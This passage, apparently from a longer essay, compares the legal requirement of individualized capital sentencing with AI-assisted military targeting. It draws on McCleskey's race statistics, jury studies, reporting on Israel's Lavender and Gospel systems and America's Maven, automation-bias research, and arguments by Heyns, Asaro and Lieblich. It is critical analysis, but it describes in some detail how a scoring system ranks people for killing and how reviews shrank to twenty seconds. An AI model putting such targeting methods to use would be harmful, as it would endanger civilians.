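Blackmun defended individualized consideration in *Walton*, but four years later he decided that the Court could not achieve both fairness and consistency. Bruce Callins had killed Allen Huckleberry during a bar robbery because Huckleberry was too slow to hand over his wallet. When the other eight justices declined to hear Callins's appeal, Blackmun dissented. Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Callins v. Collins* reprints the main parts of his dissent and Scalia's response. "A step toward consistency is a step away from fairness," Blackmun wrote. He said he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of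 death" and concluded that the death penalty, as states administered it, was unconstitutional.

Scalia welcomed Blackmun's admission that the requirements conflict but thought he had drawn the wrong conclusion. The Fifth Amendment mentions capital crimes and lets the government take life with due process, so the Constitution plainly allows executions. In Scalia's view, the justices had invented the conflicting requirements themselves, so they should abandon those requirements rather than the death penalty.

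### Race in Georgia's death sentences

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court had unusually detailed evidence about whether guided discretion works in practice. Warren McCleskey, a black man, had robbed a Georgia furniture store with three armed accomplices. A white police officer answered the silent alarm, and one of the robbers shot and killed him. McCleskey denied firing, but the jurors convicted him of murder. He offered no mitigating evidence, and they chose a death sentence.

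His lawyers relied on research by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth, who had examined more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The unadjusted death-sentencing rates differed sharply with the race of the victim.

| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
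| White defendant, black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15% | 1% |

The raw figures could be misleading if, for example, murders of white people more often happened during robberies. The researchers therefore collected 230 nonracial variables that might explain the gap. In a model that accounted for 39 of them, defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing black people. The defendant's own race mattered much less.

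Baldus testified that the effect of race disappeared in the most brutal cases, where everybody would agree on a death sentence if there was to be a death penalty at all. The effect was strongest in the middle range of cases, including McCleskey's, where prosecutors and jurors had a real choice. In that range, 34.4% of cases with white victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of those with black victims.

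These results suggest that discretion left room for prejudice, but they do not show that a mandatory death sentence would have been fairer. Georgia's prosecutors sought death far more often when the victim was white, before any juror had considered the defendant as a person. Under a mandatory law, they would still have chosen whom to charge with a capital crime. The study covered one state in one decade, so it is also weak evidence about how large the gap is today.

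The federal trial judge dismissed the research as worthless to McCleskey. Some of the criticisms were reasonable. The researchers often could not find out whether a penalty hearing had taken place or the prosecutor had offered a plea bargain, and the effect of race became less statistically significant when they added 20 more variables to the largest model. But the judge also misunderstood that model's r² of just under 0.5. It meant that the model accounted for just under half of the variation between cases, and the judge took it to mean that the model failed to predict the outcome in half of them. A model can leave half of the variation unexplained and still estimate the average effect of the victim's race accurately.

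The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid and upheld McCleskey's sentence anyway, by five votes to four. Justice Powell wrote that McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his case had discriminated on purpose. McCleskey's expert had testified that the models estimated an average effect and could not establish what had happened in a particular case.

Brennan, dissenting, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. He wrote that of every 34 people sentenced to death in cases like McCleskey's, 20 would not have received that sentence if their victims had been black. The number comes from the middle-range rates, since about 14 of the 34 would have been sentenced to death even at the lower rate for black victims. If the model is right, the victim's race decided the sentence for most of this group, but nobody can say which 20. Powell thought this uncertainty defeated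 McCleskey's claim, while Brennan believed no state should execute a man when race had more likely than not determined his sentence.

The Court had accepted statistics as proof of discrimination in hiring and in choosing people for jury service. Powell distinguished those cases partly because an employer or a jury commission applies the same few criteria repeatedly, whereas every capital jury is different and must be free to consider innumerable facts about the defendant. Officials also cannot call jurors to testify about their motives. Individualized consideration made discrimination harder to prove, because the more facts a decision-maker may weigh, the harder it is to show that a forbidden one changed the decision. The same would be true of a commander who could spare targets for any reason.

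### Innocent people on death row

Blackmun also objected in *Callins* that human error makes it certain that the system will sometimes kill the wrong person. Individualized consideration is a poor safeguard against this, because jurors weigh a defendant's childhood only after they have found him guilty, and an innocent man with an ordinary past may have little to offer in mitigation.

Scalia unintentionally gave an example in his *Callins* response when he contrasted Callins's quiet death by injection with the murder of an 11-year-old girl in another case then before the Court. North Carolina had sentenced Henry McCollum to death for her murder, but a judge threw out his conviction in 2014 after DNA evidence pointed to another man.

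In the same year, Samuel Gross and three colleagues estimated how common such mistakes are. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them, or 1.6%, had been exonerated by the end of 2004. That figure understates the error rate because many prisoners leave death row for an ordinary prison sentence, after which lawyers and judges search much less hard for errors. The researchers calculated that at least 4.1% would have been exonerated if everyone had remained under threat of execution. The share of executed prisoners who were innocent is probably lower, since officials who doubt a prisoner's guilt are more likely to spare him.

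The officer who spent a week studying Anton's life could have made the same kind of mistake.

### Jurors who make up their minds early

These arguments assume that jurors consider the defendant as an individual when the law tells them to. The Capital Jury Project, a research program that began in 1990, tested this by interviewing people who had served on capital juries. In *Foreclosed Impartiality in Capital Sentencing*, Bowers, Sandys and Steiner (1998) reported on interviews with 916 jurors from 257 trials in 11 states, which usually lasted three or four hours each.

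Interviewers asked jurors which punishment they had favored after the guilty verdict but before hearing any evidence about the sentence. Of those who answered, 28.6% had favored death, 19.7% had favored life and the rest had been undecided. Nearly half had taken a side before the defense presented its case for mercy. Of the early supporters of death, two-thirds said they had been "absolutely convinced", and about six in ten never wavered through the final vote. Another fifth supported death until the final vote and then switched to life, which Bowers and colleagues attribute mostly to reluctance to cause a hung jury.

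Many of these jurors had decided while listening to the evidence of guilt. One from Florida explained, "as I knew he was guilty, I knew he should get death". Florida had no mandatory death sentence for murder, but this juror had in effect applied one. The Supreme Court tried to prevent this in *Morgan v. Illinois* (1992), which lets defendants exclude jurors who would automatically vote for death. That safeguard depends on jurors recognizing that they would vote this way and admitting it before the trial.

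The study does not show that half of capital jurors ignore mitigating evidence. The researchers deliberately chose similar numbers of trials that had ended in life and death sentences, so their sample does not represent all capital juries. The interviews also took place after the trials, and a juror who ended up voting for death may remember being surer at the start than he was. Jurors who formed an early opinion could also still listen to the evidence, and about four in ten of them wavered or changed sides at some point. Still, 44% of the early supporters of death said they had decided guilt and punishment together, on similar considerations, compared with 18% of those who had been undecided. The separate hearing on punishment therefore seems to have added little for many of the early supporters.

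Other jurors want to follow the law but misunderstand it. Preliminary results in *Capital Jury* (Bowers, 1996) showed that jurors misunderstood the sentencing guidelines and often denied responsibility for the punishment. The completed project included 1,198 jurors from 353 trials, according to an expert statement by Foglia (2024). A juror who wrongly believes that a mitigating fact requires unanimous agreement or proof beyond a reasonable doubt may disregard evidence that the defendant has a constitutional right to have weighed.

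*The Focal Concerns of Jurors Evaluating Mitigation* also reviews research in which jurors counted some mitigating facts against the defendant. A violent childhood, for instance, might persuade one juror that the defendant deserves sympathy and another that he will always be dangerous. Both jurors have considered him as an individual, so the capital rule provides no remedy for their disagreement.

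The same article points out that interviews and mock trials are only indirect evidence of what happens in a jury room, and instead uses the forms that federal jurors complete. The form in Louis Jones's case, for example, is good evidence that somebody on the jury considered most of his mitigating factors, but it cannot show how much they mattered.

### When having discretion is enough

In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hold that the Constitution requires sentencers to show that they have considered the person. The case concerned the life sentence of Brett Jones, who is not related to Louis Jones. In 2004, when Brett was 15, he argued with his grandfather about Brett's girlfriend being in the house and later stabbed his grandfather eight times. Mississippi law made life without parole automatic for murder.

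*Miller v. Alabama* later prohibited automatic life-without-parole sentences for juveniles, so Jones received a new hearing. The judge acknowledged that he could now impose a lesser sentence but again chose life without parole. According to *Jones v. Mississippi*, a case summary by the advocacy group Campaign for the Fair Sentencing of Youth, the judge said he had considered each factor *Miller* required, and he discussed Jones's home and maturity. He did not explicitly consider whether Jones could be rehabilitated.

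Jones argued that a judge must find a young murderer permanently incorrigible before imprisoning him for life without parole, or at least explain the sentence in a way that implies such a finding. Six justices rejected the argument. Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that a system that gives the sentencer discretion is "both constitutionally necessary and constitutionally sufficient". Judges must consider the offender's youth, but they need not make any particular finding about it or explain their sentence on the record. Kavanaugh drew support from *Woodson*, *Lockett* and *Eddings*, which do not require findings about mitigating circumstances either.

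*Jones* is about prison, but Kavanaugh's reading of the capital cases matters for executions as well. In *Walton*, the Court had similarly repeated that a state satisfies the requirement of individualized sentencing by "allowing the jury to consider all relevant mitigating evidence". Blackmun, dissenting, quoted an earlier decision that set a somewhat higher standard, under which the defendant had to be allowed to present evidence and the sentencer had to be able to give effect to it. Even that standard concerns what the law lets a sentencer do, so a state can meet it even if a juror pays no attention to the evidence.

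A sentencer can be allowed to consider a defendant as an individual and still not do so. American appeals courts carefully check the statute and the judge's instructions to see whether such consideration was allowed. Whether it happened is much harder to check when jurors deliberate in secret and need not give reasons. If it was allowed, courts mostly presume that it happened, despite evidence from the Capital Jury Project that this is sometimes false.

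The difference matters when applying the capital rule to AI-assisted targeting. If the rule requires only permission, an armed force can satisfy it by authorizing an officer to reject any target the software proposes, even if he approves every one without opening the file. If it requires actual consideration, investigators would also need to know what the officer saw about the person, how long he had to think about it, and whether anything in the file could have led him to refuse.

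## How AI systems nominate people and what the approving officer decides

Whether an officer can consider a target as an individual depends partly on what the software is built to find. The computer vision in Project Maven, the American program behind the Maven Smart System, picks out vehicles and people in drone footage. Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings as targets, and its Lavender system rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

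The comparison with a mandatory death sentence fits Lavender best because software like it places a person in a class whose members the army intends to kill. His identity may be clear, but a photograph of his face can't show whether he belongs in that class. If a vehicle detector mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher, an officer can often see the mistake in the picture. Face-recognition software can wrongly match a civilian to a known militant, as the Lieber Institute at West Point warns, but that is a mistake about identity.

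These types overlap in practice. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the family homes of suspected militants among the Gospel's targets, so a building can be a target because of who lives in it.

### From surveillance data to a list of names

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The army disputes much of what they told him.

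Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, Rehak says the data include phone locations, communications, payments, video and family ties. Developers turn such data into features, measurable facts that may help distinguish militants from other people. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, gave examples in a 2021 book that describes a very similar "target machine". The examples include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

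None of these is a hostile act, and war makes some of them less informative. One of Abraham's sources pointed out that Palestinians change phones all the time in wartime, and families who flee the bombing change addresses too. A month into a war, much of the population may share a habit that set some militants apart in peacetime.

The software also needs examples to learn from. In a 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool that uses positive-unlabeled learning. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The positive examples are people the army already regards as militants. Everyone else is unlabeled, because the army has not established that they are civilians and some may be militants it has yet to find. The algorithm looks for characteristics that the positive examples share, then searches the rest of the population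 for people who have them.

The scores therefore depend heavily on who counts as a positive example. A source who had worked with the data-science team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. With these workers among the positive examples, the software will tend to give higher scores to other people who communicate like them. An officer who reviews one name at a time is unlikely to notice this mistake, because the developers made it before the software produced any names.

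The software then gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Abraham's sources described the score as the likelihood that a person is a militant, while Rehak describes it as a measure of statistical similarity to known militants. A score of 80 may mean only that someone resembles the known militants more than most people do, not that 80% of people with that score are militants. That proportion also depends on how common militants are in the population.

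Officers decide how high a score makes someone a target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that superiors constantly pressed his unit for more targets, and that on days when it had none, it attacked people with lower scores. The list peaked at 37,000 people, but its length changed with the threshold. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to flag police officers and civil defense staff. A man could therefore be added to the list without having done anything new, because the army had run out of targets and lowered the threshold. An American legislature can widen the definition of a capital crime, but it cannot apply the new definition to earlier acts.

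According to Abraham's sources, in earlier wars the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after an officer had cross-checked the evidence about each one, a process the army called incrimination. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, it decided to treat every member of the group's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. One of the officers, A., considered it clearly lawful to kill any Hamas soldier but objected to how many civilians the army allowed its officers to kill along with him. The army relied on software because there were tens of thousands of junior members and, as B. explained, it had not routinely tracked them before the war.

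### What "90 percent accurate" meant

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They concluded that the system was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time, and the army then approved it for general use, according to Abraham's sources.

A random sample of a few hundred names is enough for a fairly precise estimate. With 300, the margin of error would be about three and a half percentage points either way. It is less clear what the staff counted as correct. Abraham describes the check as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but also takes it to show that 10% of the targets did not belong to the military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the staff checked only for affiliation, more than 10% of the people on the list may have been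 civilians. The result also applied to the threshold in force at the time, and a lower threshold would normally let in more mistakes.

If the 10% error rate is accurate, the army wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list. This is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake, because it did not attack everyone on the list. Courts make mistakes too, as the estimate by Samuel Gross and his colleagues for American death rows showed, but a court may not convict a defendant on the ground that most of its earlier verdicts were right. One of Abraham's sources described a policy very close to that, under which officers who did not know whether the machine was right about a particular man could go ahead because "statistically it's fine".

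### Twenty seconds

The officers said that once the army had approved general use of Lavender, they had to treat its choices almost as orders and did not need to examine the intelligence behind them. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on the person was to confirm that the target was a man, which an officer could do by listening to the target's voice. The army used this check because it assumed that the armed groups' military wings included no women. B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. At that speed, one officer could have checked all 37,000 people in about 206 hours.

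This check could catch the mistake when the software had marked a woman, but not when it had marked a male civilian. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, who would then pass the check. Giving B. twenty minutes instead of twenty seconds would have changed little unless he had also looked at the intelligence. Critics of fast approval, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, are right to worry about time, but the question the officer has to answer matters at least as much.

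Officers made further choices after marking someone. They entered names into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a marked man came home. One source said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Officers also had to consider how many civilians a strike would kill. Two sources said the army set a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. B. said the limit later dropped to five and then rose again.

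Cost was also a consideration. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets. According to one source, this meant the army would not attack a junior militant in a high-rise building, where it would have needed a more expensive bomb. Two men with the same score could therefore live or die depending on the height of their buildings, which had as little to do with either man as the differences that troubled White in *Furman*.

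Some of the officers defended the system. One argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant and has to accept some mistakes. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His remark is a reasonable warning against assuming that more human discretion would have meant more mercy. But the older incrimination process was an alternative to both the score and the grieving soldier's judgment, because it required an officer to assemble evidence about the person. That process could not supply targets as fast as the army wanted.

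### The army's denial and later accounts

In a statement to *The Guardian*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people confirmed as targets. According to the statement, army directives require analysts to verify each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

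The description of Lavender as a mere database is hard to reconcile with footage Abraham obtained of the 2023 presentation, in which the speaker said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The claim about directives is more plausible, because officers in a hurry can skip an independent examination that a written rule requires. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used these tools. The officers' testimony is therefore good evidence that some units reduced the review to almost nothing in the first weeks of the war, but not of how many strikes followed such a review or how long the practice lasted.

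In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *Naza*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, in which soldiers describe the army's targeting methods. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, notes that the army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. He argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

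If Ben Daniel is right, examining each target individually would not remove the problem, because every strike could pass while the total remained appalling. The figure of 15,000 is weak evidence about Lavender, since it does not separate people from buildings. Ben Daniel also recounts that two days into the war Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu demanded 5,000 targets and, when he heard that the army had not approved that many, told it to bring down buildings anyway. Lavender was then only an auxiliary tool. The army approved its general use later, so the pressure for more strikes came before officers had to rely on its lists.

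In Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer identify legal duties for developers, commanders, and operators. Developers must choose the training data carefully, commanders must supervise how their forces use the system, and operators must do everything feasible to verify that each target is lawful. Wiese and Langer doubt that a 20-second check of someone's sex satisfies the operators' duty, though they do not judge any particular strike. Woodcock and Rehak go further and argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law.

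The first two duties concern choices that people make in advance for everyone the software will rate. Legislators make similar choices when they define a capital crime, but they do so in public.

### Maven in Syria, Somalia and Iran

American forces have used Maven's computer vision since 2017, and its early history shows how detecting an object differs from classifying a person. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars and *The Intercept*, describes a strike during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who later said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

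If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly found a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was to conclude that the people inside were enemies. According to Shabibi, the commander drew that conclusion, although the software had first directed attention to the vehicle.

Shabibi also used Airwars' records to compare civilian harm in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the results.

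| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or about 35 more than before. The other 19 or so of the 54 additional deaths came from a higher average number of deaths per strike.

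This comparison cannot isolate the software's effect. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the rules there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without Maven.

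The figures count against the claim that AI made targeting safer for civilians in Somalia, since they show no sign of it. But they are poor evidence about Maven today, because the technology has improved greatly since the first models. According to Katrina Manson's book on the project, those models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions.

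By 2026, Maven was supporting a much larger campaign. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran within weeks. He said the systems had shortened targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours, so the seconds presumably refer to only part of the process. Stanley did not give the figures that would be much more useful than the total for understanding the human decision: how many of the targets were people, how long an officer spent on each target and how many nominations officers rejected.

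On the first day of that war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. The building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval base until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Whatever part software played in the strike, this history illustrates a limit of human review. A file from before the wall was built would have shown the school as part of the base, so an officer who checked a nomination against that file would have confirmed the error.

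Congress heard doubts about human approval at the September 2026 hearing that Oliverio covered, and several proposals would add further requirements. A bipartisan House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This addresses the problem more directly than a general demand for a human in the loop, but the non-AI source could also be wrong, as an outdated map would be. The advocacy group ARI wants a human operator to have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

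The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". International rules may leave a gap similar to the one the bill would close. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition under discussion at the United Nations covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so software that proposes a person and waits for an officer to press a button would fall outside it.

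### Do people correct machine advice?

These proposals assume that a person with time and information will catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to trust automated output too much. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept relying on such output even when other information contradicted it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and three colleagues, reports an experiment that simulated decisions to kill. Volunteers saw a rapid series of aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and the volunteer could change the decision. The researchers had programmed the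 robot to agree or disagree at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

The volunteers were not trained officers, and they had only a fading memory of the pictures to check the robot's opinion against. Deferring to the robot was reasonable if they believed it had seen the pictures more clearly. An officer who can open an intelligence file is better placed to disagree than the volunteers were, but one who sees only a name and a score has even less to go on.

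In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short training course could leave an officer more prone to over-trusting AI than no course would, although the participants were members of the public and their answers put no lives at risk.

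Judges who receive risk scores make real decisions, and they defer much less. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examines sentencing in Virginia, where judges see a score that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The scores changed some sentences, but judges often departed from the recommendations, notably by being lenient toward young defendants. Young people score as high risk because they reoffend more often. The judges were adding a moral consideration that the score was not designed to include, since judges tend to regard youth as a reason for mercy, as the Supreme Court did in *Eddings*.

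However, people who disagree with a machine do not necessarily correct its mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable reduction in either imprisonment or reoffending. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reached a similar result in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), which analyzed a randomized trial in Wisconsin where a judge deciding on bail received a risk score in some cases and not in others. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but decisions based on the score alone would have been worse.

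The contrast between judges and Holbrook's volunteers probably has more to do with working conditions than with character. A judge has a case file, hears from a lawyer on each side, and has no superior demanding more prisoners. B. had none of these advantages. The judicial studies therefore give some reason to hope that human review can work well, but they are of little use in predicting how it will work in a busy targeting cell.

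### Statute, finding of eligibility or witness

Suppose software like Lavender gives Anton, the driver from the depot, a score of 83, and commanders have set the threshold at 80. The equivalent of his score in a capital case depends on the officer who receives it.

If the officer has orders to approve every man who scores above 80, the commanders settled Anton's fate when they chose that number. Their order corresponds to the mandatory sentencing statute, and the score corresponds to the conviction that triggers it. Lawyers say that an official who has the power to judge each case but follows a fixed rule instead has fettered his discretion. Anton is worse off than Woodson, who at least had a jury trial before his automatic sentence. The 20-second check that B. described comes close to this arrangement, with exceptions for women and for strikes that would kill too many neighbors.

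Another officer might accept the score as proof that Anton is a fighter but remain free to decide whether to attack him. The software would then perform the eligibility step and the officer the selection step. This describes part of what Abraham's sources did, since they chose whom to track and which houses to bomb. But these officers considered the price of the bomb and the number of people nearby, while a capital jury at the selection stage considers the defendant. A jury must also find eligibility itself and may not accept the answer of a formula that is wrong one time in ten.

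A third officer treats the score as a tip. She opens the file, looks for evidence that Anton himself has carried rockets, and rejects the nomination if she finds none. She can disbelieve the score, as a decision-maker can disbelieve a witness's testimony, and the IDF says its analysts use such tools in roughly this way. But nobody can cross-examine a score. If the software does not reveal which features produced the 83, the officer cannot tell whether Anton scored highly for meeting a rocket crew or for buying a dead man's phone. She has to rely on evidence from a separate source, because an analyst's report that draws on the same phone records would repeat any mistake they caused.

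The same program could produce the same score in all three cases, so inspecting the code would not show which role it plays. An investigator would need the officer's orders, a record of what was on the screen, and the number of nominations that officers refused. A low refusal rate may mean that the software is accurate or that officers are not checking its nominations, and knowing the software's error rate helps distinguish the two. If one name in ten is wrong, a careful review of 1,000 names should reject about 100, and a review that rejects five is missing nearly all the mistakes.

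An armed force could also test its reviewers by adding the files of known civilians to the queue and blocking any strike on them. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage to test whether screeners notice. Officers who approved strikes on most of these civilians would be applying something close to a mandatory sentence, even if their written instructions required them to examine every case.

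## The argument from mandatory death sentences to machine-nominated targets

Christof Heyns, who held the same UN post a few years after Alston, published a comparison in 2017 between killing by fully autonomous weapons and a mandatory death sentence. Once switched on, such a weapon selects and attacks people without anyone's approval. The comparison needs some adjustment before it applies to a list of names that an officer approves.

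### Heyns's argument

Heyns asks whether autonomous weapons can pick out lawful targets as reliably as soldiers do, and also whether they should have power over life and death even if they can. The death-penalty comparison belongs to the question of whether they should, so it has to work against a weapon that never hits the wrong person. His own statement of it takes only a paragraph. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

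1. A legislature may not decide in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die.
2. The reason is that such a law settles a matter of life and death in the abstract, and nobody then considers whether this particular person has to die.
3. The people who program or switch on a fully autonomous weapon also settle in advance, by general criteria, whom it will kill, and nobody considers the particular person before it fires.
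4. Nothing about war makes this more acceptable on a battlefield than in a courtroom.
5. Killings by a fully autonomous weapon are therefore arbitrary, even if everyone it kills is a lawful target.

Courts in many countries support Heyns's claim about legislatures, but his claim about war has much less support. He weakens it himself by conceding that decisions in war differ from decisions in court because they respond to an emergency. His only answer is that there is something disconcerting about anonymous, computerized decisions in both settings. The emergency explains why nobody expects a hearing for a man who runs at a checkpoint with a rifle, but it is a much weaker reason to deny one to a man who has been on a list for three weeks and is asleep at home.

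Heyns relies on the law of armed conflict to determine which killings in hostilities are arbitrary, so it is not obvious how a weapon that kills only lawful targets could kill arbitrarily. He replies that the law implicitly requires a deliberate human decision, an idea he takes from Peter Asaro, and that even a lawful target keeps a right to dignity. The comparison with the death penalty illustrates these claims but can't prove them.

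His other legal example is a German statute that let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. Germany's Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006, partly because it violated the dignity of the people on board. Heyns sees the same fault in the statute as in a mandatory death sentence, since legislators had decided a hypothetical case in advance. But the court was protecting innocent passengers. It saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only attackers, because they were responsible for the danger. If enemy fighters are more like the hijackers than the passengers, the ruling counts against his argument.

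He also concedes, more importantly for AI-nominated targets, that he has no objection to weapons under "meaningful human control", a standard proposed by the campaign group Article 36. He thinks commanders may even have a duty to use such weapons if they target well. He does not ask for a person to approve every shot, but somebody must "sign off" at some level on the need for force. He can imagine that programming the weapon and keeping the power to override it would be enough. That power must be real, though, and it is not if everything happens too fast for anyone to use it.

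An officer who approves each strike has more control than that, at least formally. Read at face value, Heyns's article gives no reason to object to a system like Lavender. An objection has to start from his condition that the human's power be real.

### Asaro on questioning a rule

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that a person should have to make the decision. He describes due process as essentially the right to question a rule and whether it suits the case at hand. Legislators write rules in general terms and can't foresee every case, so judges, lawyers and jurors have to deal with the cases that the rules fit badly. He argues that replacing these people with a program would undermine that right, however often the program reached the correct result.

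Some rules in the law of armed conflict need this kind of interpretation. Asaro discusses guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross on when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. The act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. If soldiers loot a shop and threaten to kill the shopkeeper, and he shoots and wounds one of them, he is still a protected civilian under the guidance because he was defending himself against unlawful violence. A program that looks for armed men who fire on soldiers would misclassify him, and an officer in a hurry might too.

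The shopkeeper needs someone to notice that he doesn't belong in the category, and a good enough program could in principle do that. But Asaro denies that any level of performance would make a program an acceptable replacement for a human being. If software became better than people at telling civilians from fighters, he would have soldiers use it as an adviser. The right he defends also changes on the battlefield, because a person targeted by a missile can't question the rule himself, as a defendant can, and depends on his attacker to do it.

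Asaro saw that an army could satisfy a demand for human involvement without getting any human judgment. He wrote that it would be easy to put a poorly trained person in front of a screen that streams a list of targets, with a button to authorize attacks. Such a person "may be no better than an automaton". Abraham's sources described something very similar twelve years after he published this. Asaro would require that the person have enough time to deliberate, suitable training, and good information, and be accountable for the decision. He also blames the designers of any system that makes rushed decisions likely.

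His definition of an autonomous weapon is also broader than most. It covers a system that either selects targets or attacks them without direct human control. Under that definition, software that in practice determines who goes on the list could count as an autonomous weapon, even if a pilot drops the bomb.

### Fettered discretion

In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) were dissatisfied with the usual explanations of why machines should not decide to kill, so they turned to administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. Lieblich presented the argument to a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016).

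The argument starts from a change in the wars that states fight. In a war between two equal armies, each side traditionally regarded the other's citizens as part of the enemy and owed them no individual treatment. Today a powerful state often uses force in a territory whose government cannot protect the people there. Lieblich argues that such a state exercises executive power over individuals and should accept some of the duties that go with it.

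One of these is the duty not to fetter discretion by following a fixed rule. Lieblich argues that this duty shows respect for the person and, because officials cannot foresee everything, leads to better decisions in the long run. He connects it to a treaty requirement that attackers take "constant care" to spare civilians. On his account, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon breaches the duty because the weapon's program fixes its responses in advance.

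The commander might say that he used his discretion when he chose to launch the weapon. Lieblich replies that if the commander cannot predict what it will do, he has not really decided about the people it kills. If he can predict its behavior exactly, the weapon is probably too simple to apply the law's complex standards. A commander who sets a threshold for Lavender falls between these two cases, because he knows the exact rule but not whom it will select.

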